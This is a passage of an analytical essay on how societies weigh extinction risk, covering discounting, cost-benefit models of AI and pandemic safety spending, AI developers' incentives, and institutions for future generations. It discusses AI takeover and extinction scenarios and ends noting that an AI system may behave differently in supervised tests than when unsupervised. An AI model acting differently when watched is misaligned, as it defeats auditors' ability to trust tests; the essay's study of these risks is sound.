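The evidence does not reveal a single public preference about how much to discount the future. This weakens a reply that a democratic government might make, that its job is to do what its citizens want and that their behaviour shows they want to discount the future. Private choices in experiments imply a discount rate of about 33 per cent, while macroeconomic models use about 5 per cent. In one of Coleman and colleagues' surveys, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society, but a different group that had to rank it against other issues placed it near the bottom.

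Some preferences also rest on mistakes. The median American in the first of these surveys thought that the world spends 2 per cent of its income on reducing extinction risk and should spend 11 per cent. Greaves and Tarsney put actual spending at 0.001 per cent, which is 2,000 times less than the median participant believed. The survey had only 185 participants, and they didn't have to pay the percentage they named, so it isn't good evidence that people would accept taxes on that scale. But it is still hard to describe present spending as the public's choice.

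Even a settled preference for discounting distant harms would justify risks people take themselves better than risks they impose on others. A smoker may accept a higher risk of cancer in thirty years for the sake of pleasure now, but that choice gives the smoker no right to expose a neighbour's child to the same risk. Most victims of a permanent harm would be in the child's position, with no say in the decision, and a majority's indifference to them would not reduce the harm.

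The appeal to preferences is more convincing as a limit on how governments may act. If citizens understood the danger, thought about it carefully and still refused to pay, a correct expected-value calculation would not by itself entitle officials to override them. People who accept the long-run argument would then have to keep trying to persuade the others.

### Does a greater danger weaken the incentive to prevent it?

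Growiec and Prettner argue that even people who understand the danger perfectly may do less about it as it grows. In their model, the only reason to discount the future is the chance of dying. Each year humanity dies out with probability *M*, and if it survives, each person dies with probability *m*.

A selfish person can enjoy something in *t* years only if humanity and that person both survive. Its weight is therefore

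(1 − *M*)^*t* × (1 − *m*)^*t*

The two dangers have the same effect, since either would end the person's life.

Now suppose people care about their descendants as much as themselves. Each year deaths multiply the size of a family by 1 − *m*, and births multiply it by 1 + *b*, where *b* is the birth rate. The weight becomes

(1 − *M*)^*t* × [(1 − *m*)(1 + *b*)]^*t*

If births exactly replace deaths, the part in square brackets equals 1 and only (1 − *M*)^*t* remains. Individual mortality then drops out of the discount rate, because descendants can enjoy what a dead ancestor cannot. The risk of extinction remains in the rate because extinction would leave no descendants.

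For example, suppose that each year a person has a 1.25 per cent chance of dying and humanity has a 0.2 per cent chance of dying out. A benefit a century from now keeps 23 per cent of its weight for the selfish person and 82 per cent for the person who cares about descendants as much as themselves. If the yearly risk of extinction rises to 1 per cent, these weights fall to 10 and 37 per cent.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat makes people less willing to invest in avoiding it, which they call the paradox of doom. They make one exception, for measures that people believe will lower the risk. That exception is very large, because the whole purpose of spending to prevent extinction is to lower the risk.

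Suppose humanity faces danger for the next ten years and will then be safe, and its future after those ten years is worth 100,000 units. A railway would bring benefits worth 100 units after the danger has passed, if anyone is alive to use it. A precaution would remove one hundredth of the danger.

| Chance of extinction in the next ten years | Expected value of the railway | Expected value of the precaution |
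|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 10 |
| 10% | 90 | 100 |
| 30% | 70 | 300 |

A greater danger makes the railway less valuable and the precaution more valuable. The paradox therefore fails when the danger is temporary and the precaution reduces it by a given fraction.

It has more force if the danger never ends. In Thorstad's model, a greater danger does not change the incentive to cut one century's risk by a given fraction, but it does weaken the incentive to make a permanent cut. Permanently halving a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent adds 1,000 years to humanity's expected future, while halving a risk of 1 per cent adds only 100. But other investments with permanent benefits lose value in the same proportion, so prevention becomes less attractive compared with spending on ourselves today, but not compared with those investments.

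The model also gives a reason to prefer precautions that work quickly. If a research programme needs 30 years to produce results and the yearly risk of extinction is 1 per cent, the chance that anyone will be alive to use them is 74 per cent. If the yearly risk is 3 per cent, the chance is 40 per cent.

Whether the paradox describes real people depends on what they believe about remedies. In one of Coleman and colleagues' surveys, 92 per cent of Americans said that humanity could take actions that would at least slightly reduce the risk of extinction, though they may still doubt that any particular proposal would work. Someone who hears a lot about the danger but nothing about a remedy could reasonably decide to enjoy the time left, so warnings are more likely to help if they come with a credible plan.

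### What does the conduct of AI developers show?

AI companies are a useful test because many people inside them take the danger seriously. According to an essay in Prospect, Jacob Coxon warned when he left Anthropic that many of those building advanced AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone within the decade. If he is right, neither disbelief nor the distance of the harm can explain why those people continue building it.

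In 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A company might do this because it cared little about the future, or because it cared a great deal but expected its rivals to continue. The Prospect essay lists money, competition between countries and past investment among the pressures on developers, along with the argument that irresponsible companies will carry on if responsible ones stop. In the earlier example of a careful and a careless company, the careful one made a catastrophe more likely by slowing down alone, so a company in that position could give future lives the same weight as present ones and still refuse to pause by itself.

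This reasoning also suits any company that wants to keep earning money, so using it is weak evidence of a company's motives. The company's response to limits on everyone would be better evidence. A developer that doesn't slow down because it fears its rivals should welcome a binding agreement under which all of them slow down, while one driven by impatience or profit should resist the agreement even when its rivals accept. The calls in 2026 for developers to slow down fit the first explanation, but a developer gives up very little by supporting a slowdown in public before there is an agreement to sign.

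OpenAI's pauses in training that year were more costly. They are evidence against the claim that competing companies can never hold back, but weaker evidence of concern for later generations. An unsafe system can bring lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation within months, so a company that cared only about the next two years might also pause. A pause also does little for the long run unless the developer uses the time to make its systems safer.

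The Prospect essay offers another explanation, from the philosopher Günther Anders. Writing after Hiroshima, he described a "Promethean gap" between what people can produce and what they can imagine. Developers can picture cured diseases and settlements in space, but the loss of control over an AI system is abstract and has no precedent. This gap is closer to scope neglect than to impatience. Some people who want faster development also think about the distant future. Elon Musk wants humanity to live on several planets, and the investor Marc Andreessen has written that any slowdown in AI "will cost lives". Their dispute with people who want more caution is largely about what to expect from the technology.

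The essay also discusses a *New York Times* editorial that compared AI with nuclear weapons and argued that society can restrain a dangerous invention "once it decides to". The history of nuclear weapons shows that even enemies can agree to some restraint, but this restraint followed the destruction of two cities, which had made the danger impossible to ignore. If the first disaster is a permanent catastrophe, there may be no chance to act afterward.

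### Are these harms still distant?

The practical objection assumes that the harm is far away, but some researchers no longer think this is true of AI. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. At a constant discount rate of 33 per cent, a death in ten years' time still has about 6 per cent of its full weight. A 10 per cent chance of losing 8.3 billion people would then count the same as 48 million deaths today, and a one-in-a-thousand chance the same as 480,000. An impatient decision maker who accepted either estimate would have to treat the risk as an emergency.

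The objection still mostly holds for a harm as distant as a leak from buried nuclear waste in 500 years. No voter or official alive today will see whether the precautions worked, and at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a billion deaths then count for less than one death now.

Lock-in falls between these cases, because it could begin soon and last for a very long time. At a discount rate of 33 per cent a year, a tyranny that lasted for ever would seem only about four times as bad as one that lasted a single year, compared with 21 times as bad at 5 per cent. Decision makers who discount this steeply might work hard to prevent such a regime, but they would have almost no reason to care whether later generations could escape it.

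## Would the interests of people alive now justify the same effort?

A government that cares nothing for later generations still has a reason to prevent a catastrophe in the next few decades, because its own citizens would die. If that reason alone justifies the effort, disputes about unborn people and the length of the future matter much less for policy.

The earlier comparison with bednets seems to count against this. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of AI safety work would save about 83,000 people now alive, or one for every $12,000, and that the same money spent on bednets would save three times as many. But governments do not usually compare spending on their own citizens' safety with the cheapest way to save a life anywhere. About 3,300 of the 83,000 would be Americans, so the United States would pay about $300,000 for each American life saved, while its agencies routinely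 accept costs of several million dollars per life.

### The value of a statistical life

Those agencies use the *value of a statistical life*, an amount per death prevented that we can infer from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $1,000 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The figure does not measure what any of them would pay to avoid certain death.

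Researchers can estimate how much people value a lower risk of death by asking what they would pay for it, or by observing choices such as buying smoke alarms and bicycle helmets or taking dangerous jobs for higher wages. American agencies rely mainly on wage data and European ones more on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of preventing one expected death was $11.8 million in 2021, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

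### A cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. Their calculation for the United States has four steps:

1. They combine Ord's estimates for the next century of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. The total is about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years is then about 1 per cent, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
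2. They list precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, including prototype vaccines, a network that monitors waste water for new pathogens, and research on AI safety.
3. They assume that these precautions would lower the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average.
4. At $7 million a life, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7 per cent for ten years leaves $646 billion.

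About $517 billion of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, so the programme passes the test even without counting anyone else. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures. If the precautions cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely, and the government valued each life at $11.8 million and used a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits would be over 20 times the cost.

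The third step has the least support. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a vast set of worlds that fit our present evidence, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This explains what the number means but gives little reason to believe it. The benefits to Americans now alive would still cover the programme's cost if it lowered the risk by 0.077 percentage points, about a 24th of the decade's total risk.

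The case for spending on pandemics doesn't depend on guesses about unprecedented disasters, because pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have come about once a century. Nearly $300 billion of the cost would go on pandemic measures. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1 to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. Preventing one would matter a great deal to people alive today, even though it would hardly affect calculations about a hundred trillion future lives.

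But the interests of people alive now do not justify every precaution. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, asteroid detection like the early NASA survey would cost about $25 million for each living person it saved. That fails the usual US cost-benefit test, even if the United States values foreign lives as highly as its own.

### What is left for longtermism to do?

Shulman and Thornley think the long-run argument "overshoots" as a guide to public policy. A government that treated the absence of future people as an overwhelming loss might pay scientists to abandon slightly risky research, or train people in sealed colonies to rebuild civilization. It might cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for this. Voters would reject such a government, so Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to campaign for ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead.

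They argue that this would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the most effective precautions against AI and pandemics already pass the ordinary test and later precautions achieve less. In their example, there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer research and better monitoring would each halve the risk, so the first one adopted removes 0.5 percentage points and the second removes only 0.25.

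This is a good reason to start with the precautions that living voters would support. But the remaining risk matters to someone who counts later generations in full. If a hundred trillion lives are at stake, eliminating the last 0.25 percentage points of risk would save 250 billion lives in expectation.

The priorities also differ. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 per cent but the existential risk from it at only 0.1 per cent. Preventing such a war is therefore a much higher priority for protecting people alive now than for ensuring the survival of humanity.

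Refuges are the clearest example of something that only longtermists have much reason to want. A bunker from which a few thousand people could rebuild civilization would save almost nobody alive today. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments spend on such things only what citizens are willing to contribute for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists could then try to persuade people to give more, but in politics they should commit to respecting the limit.

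### How much would a selfish society spend?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion about AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts with a rough calculation. If AI brings a 1 per cent risk of death and a life is worth $10 million, removing the risk is worth $100,000 a person, more than the $85,000 that the American economy produces per person in a year. If the danger comes in 20 years, people could spread the payment over that time at $5,000 a person each year, about 6 per cent of GDP.

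This seems less extravagant beside the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Jones does not claim that they chose the right amount. And $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, so the amount to spend also depends on what the money achieves. His formula is

s / (1 − s) = E × R × L

- *s* is the share of income that people should spend on reducing the risk.
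- *E* is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent.
- *R* is the risk.
- *L* is the value of the rest of a person's life, divided by what that person consumes in a year.

The formula holds when another dollar does as much good spent on safety as it does when people spend it on themselves. If a life is valued at $10 million and yearly consumption is $56,000, *L* is about 180. If *E* is 0.01 and *R* is 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent.

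Jones then builds a fuller model, in which the baseline case assumes that the danger comes once, in ten years, with a risk of 1 per cent if people do nothing. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. This rises to 29.5 per cent if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one.

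Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1 per cent of runs. In those runs the risk was tiny, money could remove little of it, or each dollar achieved little, so even the first dollar did less good than a dollar of ordinary consumption. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10 per cent, the best amount was zero in only 12.8 per cent of runs.

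### A problem with the headline figures

The 15.8 per cent does not fit Jones's own rough calculation. Spending that share of income for ten years would cost each person 1.58 years' income, or about $88,000 using his consumption figure. It would lower the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent, which is worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life.

The March 2025 draft of the paper seems to mix two units. It measures the cost of safety as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years' income, which makes safety look ten times as valuable as it should. When both are measured in single years' income, removing all the removable risk in the baseline case is worth about 0.6 of a year's income. Spending a full year's income removes half of that risk, so people would pay one year's income for a benefit worth 0.3 of a year's income, and even the first dollar spent would return only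 about 42 cents in benefits.

The table compares the draft's answers with the results of the same model when both sides are in years.

| Case | Share of GDP a year in the draft | With cost and value both in years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8% | 0 |
| Half the risk | 8.3% | 0 |
| Twice the risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0 |
| Baseline, and one future generation counts | 29.5% | 4.9% |

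On the corrected figures, a selfish society should start spending only when the risk over the decade is above about 2.4 per cent. The answer of 15.8 per cent is correct if the risk is 10 per cent. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, but those questions were not about a single decade. If the risk is 1 per cent, the model gives a large budget only when future people are counted, which Jones wanted to avoid.

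### How effective is the money?

The first dollars could still be worth spending, even though the corrected model gives zero. Jones uses a single curve for all spending, from the first million dollars to the whole of GDP, and he chose its steepness without evidence. The first projects could do far more than the curve implies, since Shulman and Thornley put current spending on catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year. The table shows what three sets of assumptions imply for Americans, with American GDP at $28 trillion in Jones's case.

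| Assumption | American lives saved per $1 billion |
|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill, AI safety | 3,300 |
| Shulman and Thornley, whole programme | 450 |
| Jones, baseline, first dollars | 41 |
| Needed to break even at $10 million a life | 100 |

The highest estimate is about 80 times the lowest, and the break-even point lies between them. None of the three estimates is based on measurements of what past spending achieved. The case from present interests avoids most of the philosophical disputes, but it depends as much as the long-run argument on knowing what the spending would achieve. It also has less room for error, because it excludes the enormous future value that could justify even a weak precaution.

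### Does a statistical life fit the death of everyone?

The $10 million figure comes from people's choices about risks of around 1 in 10,000 to themselves, in a world that would go on without them, but none of these conditions holds for extinction.

The method overstates what people could pay to remove large risks. At $10 million a life, an American should pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk and $1 million to avoid a 10 per cent risk, but most people do not have $1 million. The results also depend on income. If everyone valued their life at 180 years' consumption, a person living on $500 a year would value it at $90,000, so far fewer precautions would be worth the money in a poor country.

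Multiplying the value of a statistical life by the population also doesn't account for whether people die separately or together. A pollutant that gives each of 330 million Americans a one-in-a-million chance of dying will kill about 330 of them. A one-in-a-million chance that every American dies has the same expected number of deaths, and cost-benefit analysis values the two risks equally. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner suggest that humanity may be less willing to risk extinction than people are to risk their own deaths, because extinction leaves no descendants. If so, choices about personal safety understate how much people would pay to protect humanity.

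Shulman and Thornley add that some ways of dying are worse than others. American and British officials have recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than on preventing deaths in accidents, and Shulman and Thornley think the same should apply to preventing starvation in a nuclear winter. These errors are in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

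Jones takes the development of AI for granted and asks how much to spend on safety. Growiec and Prettner instead ask how much risk of extinction people should accept to get the benefits of AI. They imagine a benevolent planner deciding whether to let AI take over all important decisions. If the planner refuses, consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year. If the planner agrees, AI may kill everyone immediately, but if its goals match ours, consumption grows by, for example, 30 per cent a year.

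The answer depends on risk aversion, which in this model is also the rate at which extra consumption loses value (η in the Ramsey rule). The table shows the largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction at a discount rate of 3 per cent. Its last column gives this risk for people who now consume 100 times the minimum they need to survive.

| Risk aversion | Growiec and Prettner's result | If people consume 100 times the minimum |
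|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

When risk aversion is above 1, there is a ceiling on how much good consumption can do, so people near that ceiling should not risk their lives to become richer. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 and conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. But their results match the formula only if people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum, which puts them almost at the ceiling. With a more plausible ratio, the acceptable risk is still low compared with many estimates of the danger from AI, but at a risk aversion of 1.5 it is over 20 times what Growiec and Prettner report.

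At the same discount rate and a risk aversion of 1.5, the model's planner would also choose an AI takeover that was certain to end humanity, provided that extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. Nobody alive today would lose anything from an extinction that late, and discounting makes the planner nearly as indifferent to it as they might be.

### A gamble that living people might accept

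Growiec and Prettner count only the gain in consumption, but AI might also lengthen lives. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how large a one-time risk of human extinction would be worth taking if AI raised growth to 10 per cent a year. He found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality, a result he calls surprising. A rich person gains little from another dollar, but another year of healthy life may be as good as the one before. The high value of life that supports spending on safety can therefore also support accepting some risk from AI.

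Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this much further. He compares superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to dangerous heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise soon die. People alive today have an average of about 40 years left. If superintelligence ended ageing, so that everyone had the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If *x* is the risk that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

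(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below about 97 per cent.

The 97 per cent threshold is based on average length of life and is not a recommendation to accept that risk. It falls to about 44 per cent if people discount their own future at 3 per cent a year, and to 33 per cent, without any discounting, if superintelligence adds only 20 years to their lives. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once.

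The choice is rarely between releasing a technology now and never releasing it, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. In most of his cases, the best delay is a few years at most. Waiting is not worthwhile if the risk is already low or if research would barely reduce it. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study the finished system, so he often favours building it quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before release.

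Living people differ in how much they would lose by waiting. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may die during a ten-year delay, while a healthy teenager would lose little. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours an earlier release. If some other medical advance slowed ageing first, everyone could wait longer with less risk of dying before the release.

Bostrom's simplest models overstate the harm of a short delay. In these models, people have an average of 40 years left to live and a constant yearly risk of death, so 2.5 per cent of them die in each year of waiting. Bostrom puts the actual number of deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. At that rate, most people now alive would survive a delay of several years.

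In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does not claim to have settled the policy question. A preface to the online version of his paper warns that it leaves out other important factors, including an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, which he had planned and then set aside. Bostrom also lists many ways a badly designed pause could do harm, for example by moving research to less careful developers.

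### Why do later generations favour more caution?

Bostrom's paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist. In *Astronomical Waste*, where he counted possible future people as well, he gave safety a much higher priority than speed.

We can see where the difference comes from by asking how much a one-year delay must lower the risk to be worthwhile. For people now alive, a delay means that some die during the year and miss the chance of a very long life, while the rest get a better chance of one. The table gives the required fall in risk without discounting. The last column also counts a hundred trillion later lives and treats each death during the delay as the loss of one life.

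| Risk if released now | Bostrom's assumed death rate | Actual death rate | If later lives count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 points | 0.6 points | 0.00006 points |
| 20% | 1.9 points | 0.5 points | 0.00005 points |
| 50% | 1.2 points | 0.3 points | 0.00003 points |

A year's delay means about 62 million deaths. Those deaths are a noticeable share of everyone who could benefit if only people alive now count, but less than a millionth of what is at stake if later generations count too. In the second case, even a tiny improvement in safety is worth the wait. Someone who expects a 20 per cent risk and thinks another year of research would lower it to 19.9 per cent should release the system now if they count only people alive now, but wait if they also count later generations.

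Concern for future generations and the interests of people alive now agree much more on funding safety research than on delaying AI. Safety research can protect everyone without postponing any benefit, so a selfish society should pay for it if it works well enough. A long delay would mean that people alive now who expect AI to extend their lives give up years of life, mainly for the sake of others. Someone who expects only cheaper goods and a 5 per cent risk of death has little reason to hurry.

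This also affects who can safely make the decision. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than humanity as a whole should. Better safety techniques could therefore increase the total danger. Suppose an ageing executive will release a system once its risk falls below 30 per cent, and a new technique lowers the risk from 40 to 25 per cent. Without the technique, the executive waits and there is no risk yet, but with it, the executive releases the system and everyone faces a 25 per cent risk.

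Most living people care about what happens after they die. In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one defender of the analysis conceded that its person-affecting stance is only one part of a more plausible view. Parents want their children to outlive them, and many people would be sorry to see the world end even after their own deaths. If these concerns count among the interests of people alive now, they restore some of the case for caution without adding up the value of future lives.

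Some harms would begin only after everyone alive today has died, such as a leak from buried nuclear waste in 500 years. The only interests of people alive now that these harms could affect are their interests in what happens after their deaths.

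## What can make governments weigh harms beyond the next election?

People who might be poisoned by a nuclear waste leak in 500 years cannot vote, sue or lobby today. Governments neglect such harms for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

| Cause of neglect | Possible remedy | How it should work |
|---|---|---|
| Later people have no vote | A commissioner, committee or chamber that speaks for them | Somebody with an official position raises their interests before the decision |
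| Benefits arrive after the politicians who paid for them have left office | Published assessments of long-term effects, or pay that depends on later results | Politicians gain or lose now from what will happen later |
| The whole world shares the gains from safety | Treaties | Each country pays its share because the others do |

The philosophers John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, add ignorance to these causes. Even a minister who wants to protect later generations may have no good forecast of how a law will affect them. Official estimates of a law's cost usually cover at most a decade, so a government can hide a cost by postponing it beyond that period.

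### Guardians who can only report

Wales has tried hardest to make government consider the interests of future generations. Under its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, public bodies must work towards seven goals, such as a healthier Wales, and must not meet present needs at the expense of later generations. A Future Generations Commissioner advises these bodies and can formally review what they do. A body must supply evidence for the review and respond to its recommendations, but doesn't have to follow them.

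The Act produced only two such reviews in its first ten years, according to the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026), an inquiry by the Welsh parliament. Sophie Howe, the first Commissioner, carried out both and told the committee that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to get action. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, however, said it was unclear whether the reviews themselves had changed anything. Reviews are also expensive, and the Welsh Government funds the Commissioner's office, which is supposed to hold it and other public bodies to account. Howe's successor, Derek Walker, described his role as "a promoter not an enforcer".

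The Auditor General found that the Act influences planning and daily decisions in some places but is "not driving the system-wide change that was intended" (Audit Wales). Walker said that Wales was not on track to meet the seven goals. All 13 of the boards that bring together councils, health services and other local bodies are now assessing the risks of climate change, up from half before Walker's 2025 statutory report, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026). But an assessment doesn't protect anyone by itself, and nobody knows what Welsh public bodies would have done without the Act.

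The Act has had least effect where long-term aims compete with present budgets. The Commissioner asked the Welsh Government to set aside a growing sum for prevention, but the government refused because this would limit public bodies' freedom to manage their own money. Campaigners have also failed to overturn decisions in court by relying on the Act, for example when they opposed new fast food outlets. The Senedd committee wants the next government to consider letting the Commissioner start legal challenges. Its witnesses were fairly evenly divided on tougher enforcement, and some feared it would lead public bodies to stop cooperating and do only what the law required.

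Most of this evidence concerns housing, health, food and transport, so we can infer little from it about how a similar office would handle engineered pathogens or advanced AI. Such an office also cannot solve the problem of shared gains. Wales has about 0.04 per cent of the world's people, so even a commissioner who cared equally about every future Welsh person would count only a tiny part of the benefit of preventing a global catastrophe.

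Finland gives a similar task to members of parliament. Its Committee for the Future, set up in 1993, has 17 members and responds to the long-term outlook report that each government produces once a term. The committee can put a subject on the agenda but cannot veto legislation. Its members know how parliament works and can take what they learn into other debates. But they still have to win the next election, and their work on the committee does not change what voters reward.

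### Do stronger guardians survive?

Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations, who served from 2001 to 2006, could delay legislation. Witnesses told the Senedd committee that the post ended after one term because of these considerable powers. In 2008 Hungary appointed a separate ombudsman for future generations, who investigated complaints about environmental harm. In 2012 it merged its ombudsmen into one office, and the ombudsman for future generations became a deputy. John and MacAskill count both posts among institutions with vetoes or similarly decisive powers, and conclude that such institutions are currently too partisan to survive a change of government. They recommend starting with milder reforms.

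Two cases are limited evidence for that conclusion, and institutions with little power can also be abolished. The US Office of Technology Assessment could only inform Congress, and it produced 750 studies between 1972 and 1995. In a 1990 survey, 91 per cent of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful, and one analysis found that its work on synthetic fuels had helped to save about $60 billion. Congress still abolished it. An office that cannot obstruct anybody may have few people willing to defend it when money is short, even though it makes fewer enemies.

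The United Nations has had the same difficulty with an even weaker post. In September 2024, world leaders adopted the *Declaration on Future Generations*, which defines future generations as all those that do not yet exist. They also "took note" of a proposal for a Special Envoy. According to *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, an appeal from the School of International Futures, the envoy would have helped governments apply the Declaration and connected it with other negotiations, but the terms it lists include no power to block anything.

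A senior UN official said within weeks that the appointment was imminent. *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) recounts that the member states' budget committee declined to fund the post in June 2025. The United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)* page, which officially tracks the promise, now lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold". A network of officials responsible for future generations across the UN was due by 30 June 2026, but the United Nations' *Paragraph 31* lists it as still in progress. The General Assembly will review the whole Declaration in 2028.

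In March 2026 the European Commission adopted a Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness, with a commissioner in charge and a progress report due in early 2028. But much of the strategy concerns jobs, housing and health care, and its "Youth Check" screens major proposals for their effects on young people, who are already alive and will soon be able to vote. Policies that are fair to today's young people may do little for people born in 2300.

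Neither the Declaration nor the strategy does much about the gains that countries share. A treaty can assure each country that the others will do their share, but only if countries can check who is complying and withdraw some benefit from those who aren't. The Declaration is a political promise, so a country that ignores it loses only some of its reputation.

### John and MacAskill's reforms

John and MacAskill propose three reforms that governments could adopt now and one for the coming decades or centuries:

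- Research institutes inside government would publish reports on long-term trends and on the likely effects of policies. They would choose their own subjects, and parliament might have to read and answer their reports.
- A futures assembly of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens would advise on behalf of later generations. Members would serve for about two years on a salary like that of a legislator. They would have no campaigns to finance and no seats to defend.
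- Legislators would have to publish a posterity impact statement for any bill with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. Opponents could then use a bad forecast against the bill.
- An upper house of parliament would represent only future people. Its members would also be randomly chosen, some of them from among experts, and no bill could become law without its consent.

Only the last reform includes a power to block. The others rely on governments being embarrassed to ignore them, and they have some precedents. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, set up in 2016, could only give advice, but it led to the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion. The nearest model for posterity statements is the environmental impact assessment, which many countries require before a large project. A British bill introduced in the House of Lords would have required public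 bodies to consider effects at least 25 years ahead. John and MacAskill would set no end date and would not let effects count for less just because they happen later.

A posterity statement is only as reliable as its forecasts. An engineer can usually say which river a factory will pollute, but a legislator who funds AI research may be unable to tell whether it will do more good than harm. When the effects are that uncertain, each party could commission a statement that supports its own position.

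Members of the upper house would have an unusual incentive to look ahead, because their pensions would be set decades after they left office, according to how well things had turned out. If a later upper house set the pensions, its members would know that their own successors would judge them in turn, so concern for results might pass from each house to the next.

The method suits slow and visible problems such as public debt or soil loss much better than rare catastrophes. Suppose a precaution would halve the chance of a catastrophe over 30 years from 2 to 1 per cent. A house that adopted it would reach the pension date without a catastrophe 99 times in 100, compared with 98 times for a house that did nothing. Evaluators could rarely tell from the outcome alone which house had been careful, and no one could cut the pensions after a catastrophe that killed everyone. They would have to judge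 the house on well-chosen intermediate measures, such as how many laboratories meet a safety standard.

Each of the four reforms works within a single country. They could make a government more willing to sign a treaty, but they would not stop it from leaving the burden of global safety to other countries.

### Liability, insurance and audits

Other rules can reduce long-term risks even if nobody involved cares about the far future. Liability makes a company pay for the damage it does to others, which gives it a financial reason to prevent that damage. This incentive is limited because a company can't lose more than it owns.

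Suppose an AI developer with $5 billion in assets runs a system that has one chance in 1,000 each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $5 million because it can't lose more than its assets. If a safety measure that removes the danger costs $20 million a year, it would be worthwhile for society, but the developer would save money by refusing it. Mandatory insurance for the full $100 billion would change the developer's decision. A fair premium would be at least $100 million a year without the measure and almost nothing with it, and the insurer would have good reason to check that the measure was in place.

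Insurers may be unable to cover losses that large. American law requires the operators of nuclear power stations to carry insurance but caps their total liability, so compensation for damage above the cap would depend on Congress. Nobody would survive extinction to make a claim, so an insurer that cared only about money would charge nothing to cover it. Liability therefore discourages carelessness that risks extinction only indirectly, when the same carelessness could also cause accidents that leave people able to sue. Courts could strengthen this effect by awarding extra damages for an accident that might easily have been far worse.

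Harms that appear centuries later escape liability because the company responsible will probably no longer exist. A government can demand a deposit in advance, as it might for buried waste, but then somebody must protect the fund for centuries.

An independent auditor can look for weak safeguards before a company releases a system, which is a great advantage when the first accident could do permanent harm. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Auditors also need reliable tests, and an AI system's behavior in a supervised test may not show how it will behave unsupervised.

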